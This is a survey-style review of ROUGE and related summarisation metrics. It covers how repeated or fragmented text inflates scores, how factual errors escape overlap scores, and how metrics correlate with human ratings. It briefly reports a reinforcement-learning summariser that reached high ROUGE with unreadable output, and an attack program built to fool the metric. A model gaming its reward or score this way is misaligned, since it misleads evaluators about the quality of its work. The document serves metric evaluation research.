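Adding text to a summary with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.40 raises the score if more than one in five of the added words has a match in the reference. Repeated text can meet this threshold if the reference uses the same words several times, as happens in long references with common words and the names of main characters.

*SNaC* (2022), a study of coherence errors in book summaries, measured this effect by damaging summaries from a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model in three ways and scoring the results. The last row of the table gives scores for different human-written summaries of the same books.

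| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries | 41.9 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 0.51 |
| Sentences in random order | 41.9 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 0.51 |
| Half of the sentences repeated | 44.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 0.49 |
| Names and common word pairs only | 42.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 | 0.26 |
| Human-written summaries | 45.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 0.53 |

Repeating half of the sentences raised ROUGE-1 by almost three points, which closed most of the gap to the human-written summaries. ROUGE-2 fell slightly, presumably because few word pairs occur often enough in the reference to match the repeats. Shuffling the sentences lowered only ROUGE-L.

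Each entry in the fourth row is a list of the names from the model's summary and a stock of frequent word pairs such as "of the" and "that he". These lists still beat the intact summaries on ROUGE-1 and come within a point of them on the other two ROUGE scores, though the model had already chosen which characters and places to mention. BERTScore drops by half on the lists, but it doesn't change when sentences are shuffled and barely changes with repetition.

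### Text built to score well

Other researchers have written programs solely to get high scores with bad text. Jonas Sjöbergh's *Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool* (2007) describes an early one, which builds a Markov model of which words tend to follow which in the source text and greedily selects words from it. The output got high ROUGE scores, although human readers would not have considered it good summarisation.

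Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, attacked ROUGE on CNN/Daily Mail with a two-step program. First, a neural network predicts from the article whether each word will appear in the reference zero times, once or twice. This can work because about three-quarters of the words in the references also occur in the articles. Second, the program puts the resulting bag of words in order. It finds the longest run of consecutive words in the article that are all in the bag, copies that run into the output, removes its words from the bag, and repeats until the bag is empty or the remaining runs are too short.

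The program's output consists of fragments. One example, about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, includes "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew." The table compares the program's average test-set scores with those of two real summarisers. SimCLS was the highest-scoring summariser in the comparison.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
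| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 |
| Fragments of at least three words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 |
| Fragments of at least two words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 |

The fragments scored higher on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L than every summariser that Mu and Lim compared, but both sets scored below BART and SimCLS on ROUGE-2. Allowing shorter fragments lowered ROUGE-2 while raising the other two scores. Requiring a high ROUGE-2 score therefore gives some protection against this attack, but not much, since fragments still scored 20.39, over three points more than the pointer-generator, a well-known summariser from 2017 that scored 17.28.

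Replacing ROUGE with a newer metric may not solve the problem. Mu and Lim found that a single full stop, submitted as the summary of any article, averaged about 89.2 points on BERTScore in its default setting, higher than any summariser they tested.

They suggest screening candidates for grammar before scoring them, and tried two checks on 100 articles. An automatic grammar corrector separated the broken text from all six real summarisers. A second check, which compares the grammatical relations in the candidate with those in the reference, was less successful. The broken text scored 0.168, just below BART's 0.170 and above two of the other summarisers.

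### Systems that matched people on ROUGE

ROUGE scores can diverge from writing quality even when no one is trying to game the metric. *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) analysed the DUC results from 2005 to 2007. The task was to answer a question in at most 250 words using 25 to 50 news articles. Ten people also wrote summaries under the same rules as the programs. NIST's assessors rated every summary from 1 to 5 on five linguistic qualities: grammar, lack of redundancy, clarity of reference, focus, and structure. They also rated content responsiveness, meaning how much of the summary's information helped to answer the question. Bad writing was supposed to affect this rating only where it made the information harder to understand.

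Over the three years, the programs' ROUGE scores rose until the best were statistically indistinguishable from the human writers' scores. The programs' content ratings also rose, but all remained significantly below those of the human writers. Part of this gap arose because the assessors had written the human summaries and favoured their own. In 2007 they gave their own summaries an average of 4.87 and their colleagues' summaries 4.65. That difference of 0.22 is small compared with the gap between the human writers and the programs, whose averages were below 3.

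Conroy and Dang traced some of the remaining gap to unfinished sentences. Many programs filled the 250 words exactly, even if that meant stopping halfway through a sentence. This is sensible under a recall score, because half a sentence can add matches and cannot lower the score. In 2007, 17 programs ended their summaries with a fragment and 15 with a complete sentence.

| Average score | Complete sentence | Fragment | Significant difference? |
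|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.24 | yes |
| Content responsiveness (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.46 | yes |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.098 | 0.092 | no |

Assessors scored the content of the summaries with unfinished sentences a third of a point lower, but the two groups' ROUGE-2 scores hardly differed. The summaries came from different programs, so the programs that finished their sentences may also have been better in other ways.

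Combining several versions of ROUGE did not make up for their failure to measure writing quality. Conroy and Dang searched for the mixture of seven overlap scores that best predicted overall responsiveness, a 2006 rating that covered readability as well as content. Among the programs, no mixture did better than ROUGE-L alone, which had a correlation of 0.854 with the rating. Adding the assessors' ratings for grammar and focus raised the best correlation to 0.894.

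### Why the weakness matters less for fluent systems

ROUGE's designers meant it to stand in for DUC's coverage scores, and it would have done this less well if it had also reflected writing quality. Lin and Hovy had evidence for this, since the rank correlation they found fell from 0.99 for single words, with stopwords removed, to 0.53 for runs of three words and 0.51 for runs of four. They explained that longer n-grams reward grammaticality more than content, and that extractive summaries "do not really suffer from grammar problems".

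Matching word order strictly can also penalise correct text. In one of Lin and Hovy's examples, the reference lists "United States, Japan, and Taiwan" and the candidate lists "United States, Taiwan, and Japan". The candidate is correct, but once "and" is removed, the two lists share only one of three bigrams and no trigrams.

If all the competing systems copy whole sentences, their output is about equally grammatical, and a measure of content can rank them well without measuring grammar. Conroy and Dang's figures support this. Among the programs alone, ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.88 with content responsiveness in 2007. The score was misleading when used to compare programs with people, who differed from them in writing as well as content. Mu and Lim note that summarisation later moved from copying sentences to generating them, which removed the guarantee of intact sentences, but researchers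 kept the same metric.

Plain word-counting also responds more predictably to irrelevant text than some of its replacements do. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, added up to five sentences from unrelated documents, one at a time, to summaries of scientific papers. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell at every step, as F1 must when the added words match little. BERTScore showed no usable trend. Language models acting as judges were inconsistent. With Llama 3.3, the coherence rating fell but the relevance rating failed the test, while with Prometheus, a smaller model, relevance passed. These results call for caution because the study also reports that ROUGE fell as the researchers rebuilt a summary sentence by sentence, which the formula rules out if the complete summary is the reference.

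ROUGE can be defended as a content measure because something else usually makes the summaries fluent, so the score only has to compare their content. An extractive program copies fluent sentences from the source article. A neural summariser usually learns fluency by predicting human-written summaries one word at a time, which is why Mu and Lim accept that their attack doesn't show existing summarisers to be bad.

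A high ROUGE score no longer indicates a readable summary once a program searches for the highest-scoring output. Only a tiny fraction of the word sequences that overlap heavily with a reference are readable summaries, and the formula does not favour them. Such a program would choose "the court rejected the appeal on", which scores 0.92, over "the court rejected the appeal", which scores 0.83. The high correlations from DUC don't address this problem, because the conference's assessors never graded the kind of text such a search can find. Training can also produce such text. *Abstractive Text Summarization based on Language Model Conditioning and Locality Modeling* (Aksenov, Moreno-Schneider et al., 2020) describes an earlier model, trained purely by reinforcement learning, that had high ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but produced unreadable summaries.

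## What ROUGE misses in factual content

A summary can be fluent, share most of its words with the reference and still be false. The table gives F1 scores for five candidates, again with "the court rejected the appeal on monday" as the reference.

| Candidate | Same facts as the reference? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on monday the court rejected the appeal | yes | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
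| a court rejected the appeal on monday | yes | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| the court rejected the appeal on tuesday | no | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| the court upheld the appeal on monday | no | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| the court never rejected the appeal on monday | no | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

All three false sentences score higher on ROUGE-L than the true sentence that begins with the date. Inserting "never" lowers the score very little, because all seven words of the reference still match and only precision falls, to 7/8.

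ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so changing "monday" to "tuesday", which gets a fact wrong, leads to the same three scores as changing the first "the" to "a", which barely alters the meaning. Over a whole summary, "the" usually counts for more than any name or number because it occurs more often. Removing stopwords excludes "the", but a name or number then counts only as much as any other remaining word.

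An error also lowers the score less as summaries get longer. Suppose the candidate and the reference both have 53 words, the average length of a CNN/Daily Mail reference, and the candidate scores 40 points on ROUGE-1. Replacing one matching word with a false one lowers the score by 1.9 points. Inserting "not" lowers it by only 0.4 points, and raises it if the reference has an unmatched "not" somewhere else.

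Some factual errors introduce no new words. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) describes a model's summary of an article about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student after the student opened fire at a school. The summary stated that Olson had opened fire. If the reference were "the teacher tackled the gunman", the candidate "the gunman tackled the teacher" would score 1.00 on ROUGE-1, 0.75 on ROUGE-2 and 0.60 on ROUGE-L.

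Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, tested whole summaries in this way. They had GPT-4o falsify every sentence in the reference summaries for a set of films by changing a few words. Scored against the originals, the falsified summaries got 81.6 points on ROUGE-L, while GPT-4o-mini's summaries of films from the same dataset got 12.7. Jeong and colleagues' own fact-checking score fell from 95.4 to 40.8. They deliberately kept the edits small, so the test shows how little ROUGE responds to falsehood when the wording hardly changes. Errors that involve more rewording would lower the ROUGE score further, but so would harmless rewording.

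### Agreement with the reference and support in the source

People can check a summary's facts against the reference or the source. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, regardless of the reference. ROUGE compares a summary only with the reference, so a faithful summary can score badly. If the court article also reports that a company must pay a fine, "the company must pay the fine" is faithful, but it scores only 0.31 on ROUGE-1 because the only word it shares with the reference is "the".

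ROUGE is only a rough guide, even to whether a summary agrees with the reference's facts. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) compared five versions of a program that summarises medical trials. Their ROUGE-L scores were similar, but when a doctor checked 100 summaries from each version against the human-written references, 34 from one version and 54 from another showed moderate to strong factual agreement.

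References can also contain material that the source lacks. Some of it is left over from automatic collection. Kryściński and colleagues found flaws such as links to other stories and placeholder text in about 4% of the references in the CNN/Daily Mail test set. Material missing from the source is much more common in XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Its references are the articles' introductory sentences, written by journalists, which often include a first name, a date or background that the rest of the article does not repeat.

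References that contain information missing from the article reward a model for inventing details. For example, the reference might be "the supreme court rejected the appeal on monday" when the article never identifies the court.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| the court rejected the appeal on monday | 0.93 |
| the supreme court rejected the appeal on monday | 1.00 |
| the district court rejected the appeal on monday | 0.88 |

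The faithful candidate loses points for leaving out "supreme". Under the previous section's rule for added words, inserting a guess here raises the expected F1 if the guess is right more than about 47% of the time, and the threshold is lower for summaries with lower scores. This calculation does not depend on whether the article supports the guess.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how common unsupported content is in XSum summaries. For each of 500 articles, three trained annotators examined the reference summary and the outputs of four summarisers and marked any words that the article did not support. They distinguished content that misrepresented the article from content that added to it. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

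| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Misrepresents the article | Adds to the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 30.0 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 30.9 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 32.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer initialised from BERT | 38.4 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Human-written reference | – | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The references contained unsupported content about as often as the models' summaries did, but the journalists knew the story. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions to be true and did not check them. Annotators did check the models' unsupported summaries, using Wikipedia and web searches, and found most of them false. Even for the best model, which was initialised from BERT, only 34.7% of summaries were either faithful or true despite their unsupported content. The models had apparently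 learned to add the kind of detail that journalists add, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge of the story.

This model, the most faithful of the four, also had the highest ROUGE scores. But it led the others by six points or more on ROUGE-1 while producing unsupported summaries only 2 to 6 percentage points less often. Scores for individual summaries could be badly misleading. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The pointer-generator's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" and scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, far above that model's average of 30.0. Another model's summary of the article included the year 2016, which ROUGE counted as a match because the year appeared in the reference, although the article did not mention it.

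### Checking a summary against its source

Two main kinds of automatic check compare a summary with its source. The first tests whether the source entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. Developers train a language model on sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. If the source is "the court rejected the appeal on Monday", the model should label "judges dismissed the appeal" as entailed and "the court upheld the appeal" as a contradiction.

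Many of these models can read only short texts. For a long document, the checking program therefore finds the K source passages most similar to each summary sentence, scores the sentence against each passage and keeps the best result. If M is the entailment model's score, s is a summary sentence and d₁ to d_K are the passages, then

$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{k} M(s, d_k)$$

and the summary's score is the average over its sentences.

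The second kind of check uses question answering. One program generates questions from the summary, such as "What did the court do with the appeal?" Another answers each question twice, once from the summary ("upheld it") and once from the source ("rejected it"). A mismatch suggests an error. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) proposed such a check, called QAGS, partly because a small factual error can have little effect on an overlap score when the rest of the text matches closely.

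### Tests against human fact-checking

Kryściński and colleagues had people rate the outputs of 13 summarisers on 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Five people rated each summary for consistency with the source, among other qualities. With one reference summary per article, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE and consistency was between 0.03 and 0.08, and it was no higher with ten. ROUGE did just as badly on relevance, the quality it should measure best, so this is weak evidence that it has a special problem with facts. Noise in the ratings may explain part of both results. Kryściński and colleagues also manually checked 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual errors in 60.

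Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected more detailed judgements in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Their FRANK benchmark has 2,250 summaries from nine summarisers, covering 500 articles, half from CNN/Daily Mail and half from XSum. Three annotators judged whether each sentence was factual and, if not, chose from seven types of error. At least one sentence was wrong in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. *FEQA* (2020) also found more errors and lower agreement among annotators on XSum, where summaries are more abstractive.

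This difference between datasets can make a metric look better than it is. A metric that gave all XSum summaries low scores would seem to detect errors, even if it could not distinguish a true XSum summary from a false one. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which remove the effects of the dataset and the summariser. The table shows their results alongside those of Maynez and colleagues, who used rank correlations without this correction.

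| Metric | Maynez and colleagues, XSum | FRANK, CNN/Daily Mail | FRANK, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

ROUGE has a weak positive correlation with factual accuracy in all three columns. Entailment does much better in two of them. In the third, XSum in FRANK, the entailment checker (FactCC) trails ROUGE on the Pearson correlations shown here but leads ROUGE-1 on rank correlation, 0.25 to 0.09. FactCC was trained on CNN/Daily Mail articles with artificial errors, which may not resemble the additions common on XSum. Question answering beat ROUGE only on CNN/Daily Mail, and only slightly.

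FRANK's error types help explain ROUGE's weak correlation. ROUGE-L mostly detected statements that went beyond the article, presumably because invented words are less likely to appear in the reference. It failed to detect sentences that gave an event the wrong action, participants or circumstances. Such sentences can still use the right words, as in the summary that identified the teacher as the gunman.

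Choosing summaries by ROUGE can therefore mean choosing less faithful ones. Maynez and colleagues used the entailment score to pick one of the four models' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single model, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Three of the four models had much lower ROUGE scores than the fourth, so picking their summaries was likely to lower the score.

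### Errors in the source-based checks

A poor summary can easily pass an entailment check. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article entails any sentence copied from it, so they recommend using entailment together with a reference-based score such as ROUGE. This weakness also matters when researchers use entailment checks as training rewards.

Question-answering checks can also miss a false claim, because a question written from a false summary can include the claim and still have an answer in the source. One summary that annotators had marked as unsupported described the collapse of a coal mine in South Yorkshire. The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, found the answer "coal" in the article, and so missed the problem. Maynez and colleagues suggest that such errors build up across the steps of generating questions, answering them and comparing the answers.

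Source-based checks can also give different scores when the wording changes but the facts don't. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o edit summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers in seven ways meant to preserve their factual accuracy. One edit substituted an equivalent negation, such as "did not accept" for "rejected". The edits changed the scores of all six checks to some degree. UniEval, which frames evaluation as a series of questions, mishandled the negations on all three datasets. MiniCheck, a sentence-level fact-checker, was more stable but also handled them poorly, especially in legal texts.

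A metric that works well on one kind of document may not work well on another. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets. SummaC, an entailment check, had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 with human judgements on scientific papers and almost none on patents. Newer summarisers are still difficult to evaluate. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best entailment score had a correlation of only 0.30 with human faithfulness ratings. Entailment scores were least informative about unsupported claims, the errors they might seem best suited to catch. The human ratings covered just 51 summaries, so these correlations are imprecise.

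### Overlap scores on language-model summaries

Maynez, Kryściński, Pagnoni and their colleagues studied summarisers that predate today's large language models. Three studies from 2025 tested ROUGE on text written by language models. The table gives ROUGE's rank correlations with human judgements of factual accuracy or, for the opinion articles, with faithfulness scores set by the researchers. It also shows the strongest and weakest dedicated fact checks in each study.

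| Texts summarised | ROUGE-L | Strongest fact check | Weakest fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Books | −0.18 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Political opinion articles | 0.33 | 0.71 | −0.02 |
| Hotel descriptions | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

ROUGE is of some use for judging factual content. On everything except books, it beat at least one method designed for that task, though the best method was always clearly ahead. The results for stories and books come from Jeong and colleagues, whose own metric was the strongest on both. They attribute ROUGE's performance against some other metrics to its sensitivity to repeated names and places. They do not specify which text they compared the summaries with for these correlations.

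The opinion articles come from *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025). Ri and colleagues built 370 summaries with known amounts of false content. Annotators marked the main points of each article, and a language model rewrote them as short statements. The researchers then combined some of these statements with false points, which either came from the opposing political side or reversed a point in the article. A summary's faithfulness was the share of its points that were correct.

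The figure of 0.33 is for ROUGE-L precision. ROUGE-L recall, the form closest to Lin's original, had a correlation of −0.04, as expected, since it does not penalise additions. A language model used as a judge had the highest correlation, at 0.71. But when picking the more faithful of two summaries of the same article, the judge was right only 54% of the time, compared with 71% for ROUGE-L precision and 77% for AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency. The judge gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, so ties may account for some of its failures.

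*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) measured overlap with the source for 120 one-line highlights that language models had written from hotel descriptions. About 20 people judged whether each highlight contained an error. A simple count of the words a highlight shared with its description had a correlation of 0.63 with these judgements, well above ROUGE-L's 0.41 and close to the best entailment model's 0.67. An older entailment model reached only 0.08.

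Counting words works well here because a highlight is short and stays close to its source, so a word missing from the description is often an invention. For example, one highlight that the researchers used to test the annotators' attention described views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Comparing a highlight with its source instead of a reference also removes the incentive to guess what the reference contains. It does not solve the problem of reversed facts, and Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation easily distorts word overlap. The highlight "the hotel has a pool" shares four of its five words with the description "the hotel has no pool".

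## How well ROUGE agrees with human judgement

People judge a summary on more than its factual accuracy. Studies that compare ROUGE with these broader judgements report two kinds of correlation. System-level correlation shows whether ROUGE scores rank summarisation systems in the same order as human ratings do. Researchers average each system's scores and ratings over all the documents, then correlate the averages. Summary-level correlation shows whether the summaries of a document that people rate higher also get higher ROUGE scores. Researchers calculate this correlation for each document, then average the results.

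Write x_ij for the ROUGE score of system i's summary of document j, z_ij for its human rating, and M for the number of documents. Then

$$r_{\text{sys}} = \text{corr}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_j z_{ij}\right) \qquad r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{corr}\left(x_{ij},\ z_{ij}\right)$$

where each correlation runs across the systems. The table gives invented ROUGE-1 scores and human ratings (from 1 to 5) for three systems and two documents.

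| System | Document 1: ROUGE | Document 1: rating | Document 2: ROUGE | Document 2: rating | Average ROUGE | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 32 | 2 | 31 | 2.0 |
| B | 28 | 4 | 46 | 3 | 37 | 3.5 |
| C | 44 | 3 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 4.0 |

C ranks first, B second and A last on both averages, so the system-level correlation is 1. On document 1, only one of the three pairs of summaries (A and C) is in the same order under ROUGE and the human ratings, so Kendall's correlation is 1/3 − 2/3, or −0.33. On document 2, two of the three pairs are in the same order, so it is 0.33. The summary-level correlation is the average of these two values, 0.

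ROUGE usually correlates better with human judgement at the system level than at the level of individual summaries, because averaging over many documents cancels out much of its error. Lin's 2004 correlations were all system-level. Methods that use ROUGE to choose between outputs for the same document, such as reinforcement learning, depend on the summary-level correlation instead.

### Two sets of ratings for CNN/Daily Mail

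Several earlier sections use the ratings from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Three experts and five crowd workers rated the 16 models' summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency with the article's facts, fluency of each sentence, and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). The table gives system-level Kendall correlations with the experts' ratings, using 11 references per article.

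| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Extractive density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ROUGE should agree with experts most on relevance, since it measures shared content. Even there, ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.41 means it puts about 29% of system pairs in the opposite order to the experts. ROUGE-L, a popular choice, has the lowest correlation of the three on every quality.

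ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 do better on consistency and fluency, which they were not designed to measure. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is because most of the models copied heavily from the article. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Extractive density, which measures the length of the passages a summary copies and uses no reference, predicts consistency better than any of the three ROUGE scores shown. ROUGE's correlation with consistency may therefore not hold for summarisers that reword more.

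Some of the misrankings are large. Bottom-Up, a model that restricts which parts of the article it may copy, beat the baseline of copying the first three sentences on all three ROUGE scores, with 41.2 to 39.9 on ROUGE-1. But the experts rated it lower on all four qualities. Its average rating was 2.73 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for the baseline, and 3.38 for relevance, compared with 4.14.

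The human ratings also have problems. The crowd workers' scores barely correlated with the experts' scores. The experts' agreement with one another was initially 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they could see one another's scores and reconsidered outlying ones.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, reached a more favourable result for ROUGE on the same dataset. Their collection, REALSumm, contains summaries that 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, produced for 100 articles. They split each reference into short facts, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which ones a reader could infer from each summary. One reference about a football match gave 13 facts, such as "Bayern Munich beat Porto", and the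 summary by the BART system covered seven of them. ROUGE-2 tracked the scores based on these judgements significantly better than the seven other metrics did, both among the abstractive systems and across all 25. Two metrics that had done best on data from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) did poorly.

REALSumm asked workers to judge how much of the reference a summary covered, which is close to what ROUGE measures, while SummEval asked experts to judge how well the summary represented the article.

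REALSumm also shows that system-level correlation can be lower than summary-level correlation. MoverScore, a metric based on word embeddings, had a Pearson correlation with human judgement of 0.05 when comparing the extractive systems and 0.74 when comparing their summaries of the same article.

None of these correlations is precise. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew systems and documents at random, allowing repeats, and recomputed the correlation each time. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval's relevance ratings, 95% of the results fell between −0.09 and 0.84. This means ROUGE-2 might misorder anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs, though Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely. On the 2008 TAC data, which cover 58 systems, the range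 was 0.49 to 0.74.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that any other metric is better. Of nine alternatives to ROUGE, Deutsch and colleagues singled out BERTScore and QAEval as improving on it in some settings. QAEval generates questions from the reference summary and checks whether the candidate summary answers them.

### Strong systems and small differences

Most of the older evidence for ROUGE comes from DUC and TAC, whose systems were weaker than modern ones. Peyrard (2019) argued in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* that this evidence may not apply to modern systems. Metrics that produced similar rankings of the DUC and TAC summaries disagreed strongly about high-scoring summaries, and there were too few human ratings of high-scoring summaries to decide which metric to trust.

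Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated Peyrard's main experiment and found that metrics disagree about poor summaries as much as about good ones when the summaries are close in score. For each of nearly 11,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles, they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps recombining its best candidates, to build about 419 extractive summaries of varying quality. They then divided each article's range of scores into thirds. ROUGE-2 and BERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 with each other across all the summaries, but only 0.32 within the bottom third, 0.41 within the middle and 0.36 within the top. Peyrard had compared the full range with progressively narrower slices at the top, which made high quality look like the cause of the disagreement.

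Both of these experiments compare metrics only with one another, but REALSumm provides some evidence of how well metrics agree with people. Bhandari and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the systems that people rated highest. When extractive and abstractive systems were grouped together, this lowered every metric's correlation with human ratings, in some cases below zero. Among abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high however few systems remained. They did not test these results for significance because so few systems were left.

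Researchers mostly use ROUGE to compare systems with similar scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed recent conference papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. It then recomputed the Kendall correlation with human judgement using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other.

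| Pairs of systems | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs at most 0.5 points apart on ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

For a typical published improvement, ROUGE therefore predicted people's preference about as well as chance. Its respectable overall correlation came mostly from correctly ranking pairs 5 to 10 points apart.

Random variation in ROUGE does not explain the failure. Deutsch and colleagues scored the systems on the full test set of more than 11,000 articles, and at that size the ROUGE ranking barely changes from one random sample of articles to another. The human ratings cover only 100 articles and produce much less stable rankings, so some of the disagreement may be error on the human side. In addition, only about a fifth of SummEval's system pairs are within 0.5 points of each other. Deutsch and colleagues present their figures as best estimates.

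Human evaluations of the usual size can't settle such close comparisons either. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) calculated a study's chance of detecting a real difference between two systems one or two ROUGE points apart. The chance was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500. Studies typically use 50 to 100 articles, which gives the conventional 80% chance of detection only when the systems are more than five points apart.

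### Agreement depends on the question people answer

Liu and colleagues wanted a human score that different raters could reproduce. They split each reference into atomic content units, single facts too small to divide usefully, such as "Oscar is Brazilian" and "Oscar was taken off at half time". Crowd workers then marked which units appeared in the candidate, and the score is the share that did. Agreement between workers was about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.66 for crowd workers on REALSumm and 0.49 for those on SummEval.

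They collected about 22,000 such scores for 28 systems on three datasets, CNN/Daily Mail, XSum and SAMSum (chat conversations). The table gives Kendall correlations with the recall versions of ROUGE and BERTScore. The last row is for GPT-4 as a judge, which read the texts and gave a rating according to written instructions.

| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail, systems | CNN/Daily Mail, summaries | XSum, systems | XSum, summaries | SAMSum, systems | SAMSum, summaries |
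|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

These are some of the best results for ROUGE on modern systems. At the system level, ROUGE did at least as well as BERTScore everywhere, and on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum its summary-level correlations were well above the GPT-4 judge's. Its summary-level correlations were still much lower than its system-level ones, and were lowest on XSum, where the references reword the article most.

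However, atomic content units measure agreement with the reference. To see how much that matters, Liu and colleagues had workers rate 12 CNN/Daily Mail systems on 100 articles in three other ways. Some workers saw only the summaries, some judged how well the summaries covered the article's important information, and some judged how similar the summaries were to the reference. The table shows how the resulting system scores correlate with ROUGE-1 F1 (Kendall) and with summary length (Pearson).

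| What the raters judged | ROUGE-1 | Summary length |
|---|---|---|
| The summary on its own | −0.06 | 0.83 |
| The summary against the article | −0.21 | 0.88 |
| The summary against the reference | 0.84 | −0.55 |

ROUGE scores agreed closely with human ratings when raters compared summaries with the reference, but disagreed slightly when raters compared them with the article. Readers normally have no reference summary, so comparison with the article seems closer to real use.

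That comparison is also an imperfect measure of quality. Scores from raters who had the article correlated at 0.93 with those from raters who had never seen it, and both groups favoured longer summaries. Many raters seem to have judged by general impression, whatever the instructions said. In a small check on four raters, a rater's own score for a summary without the article predicted their score with it better than other raters' scores with the article did.

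### Prompted language models

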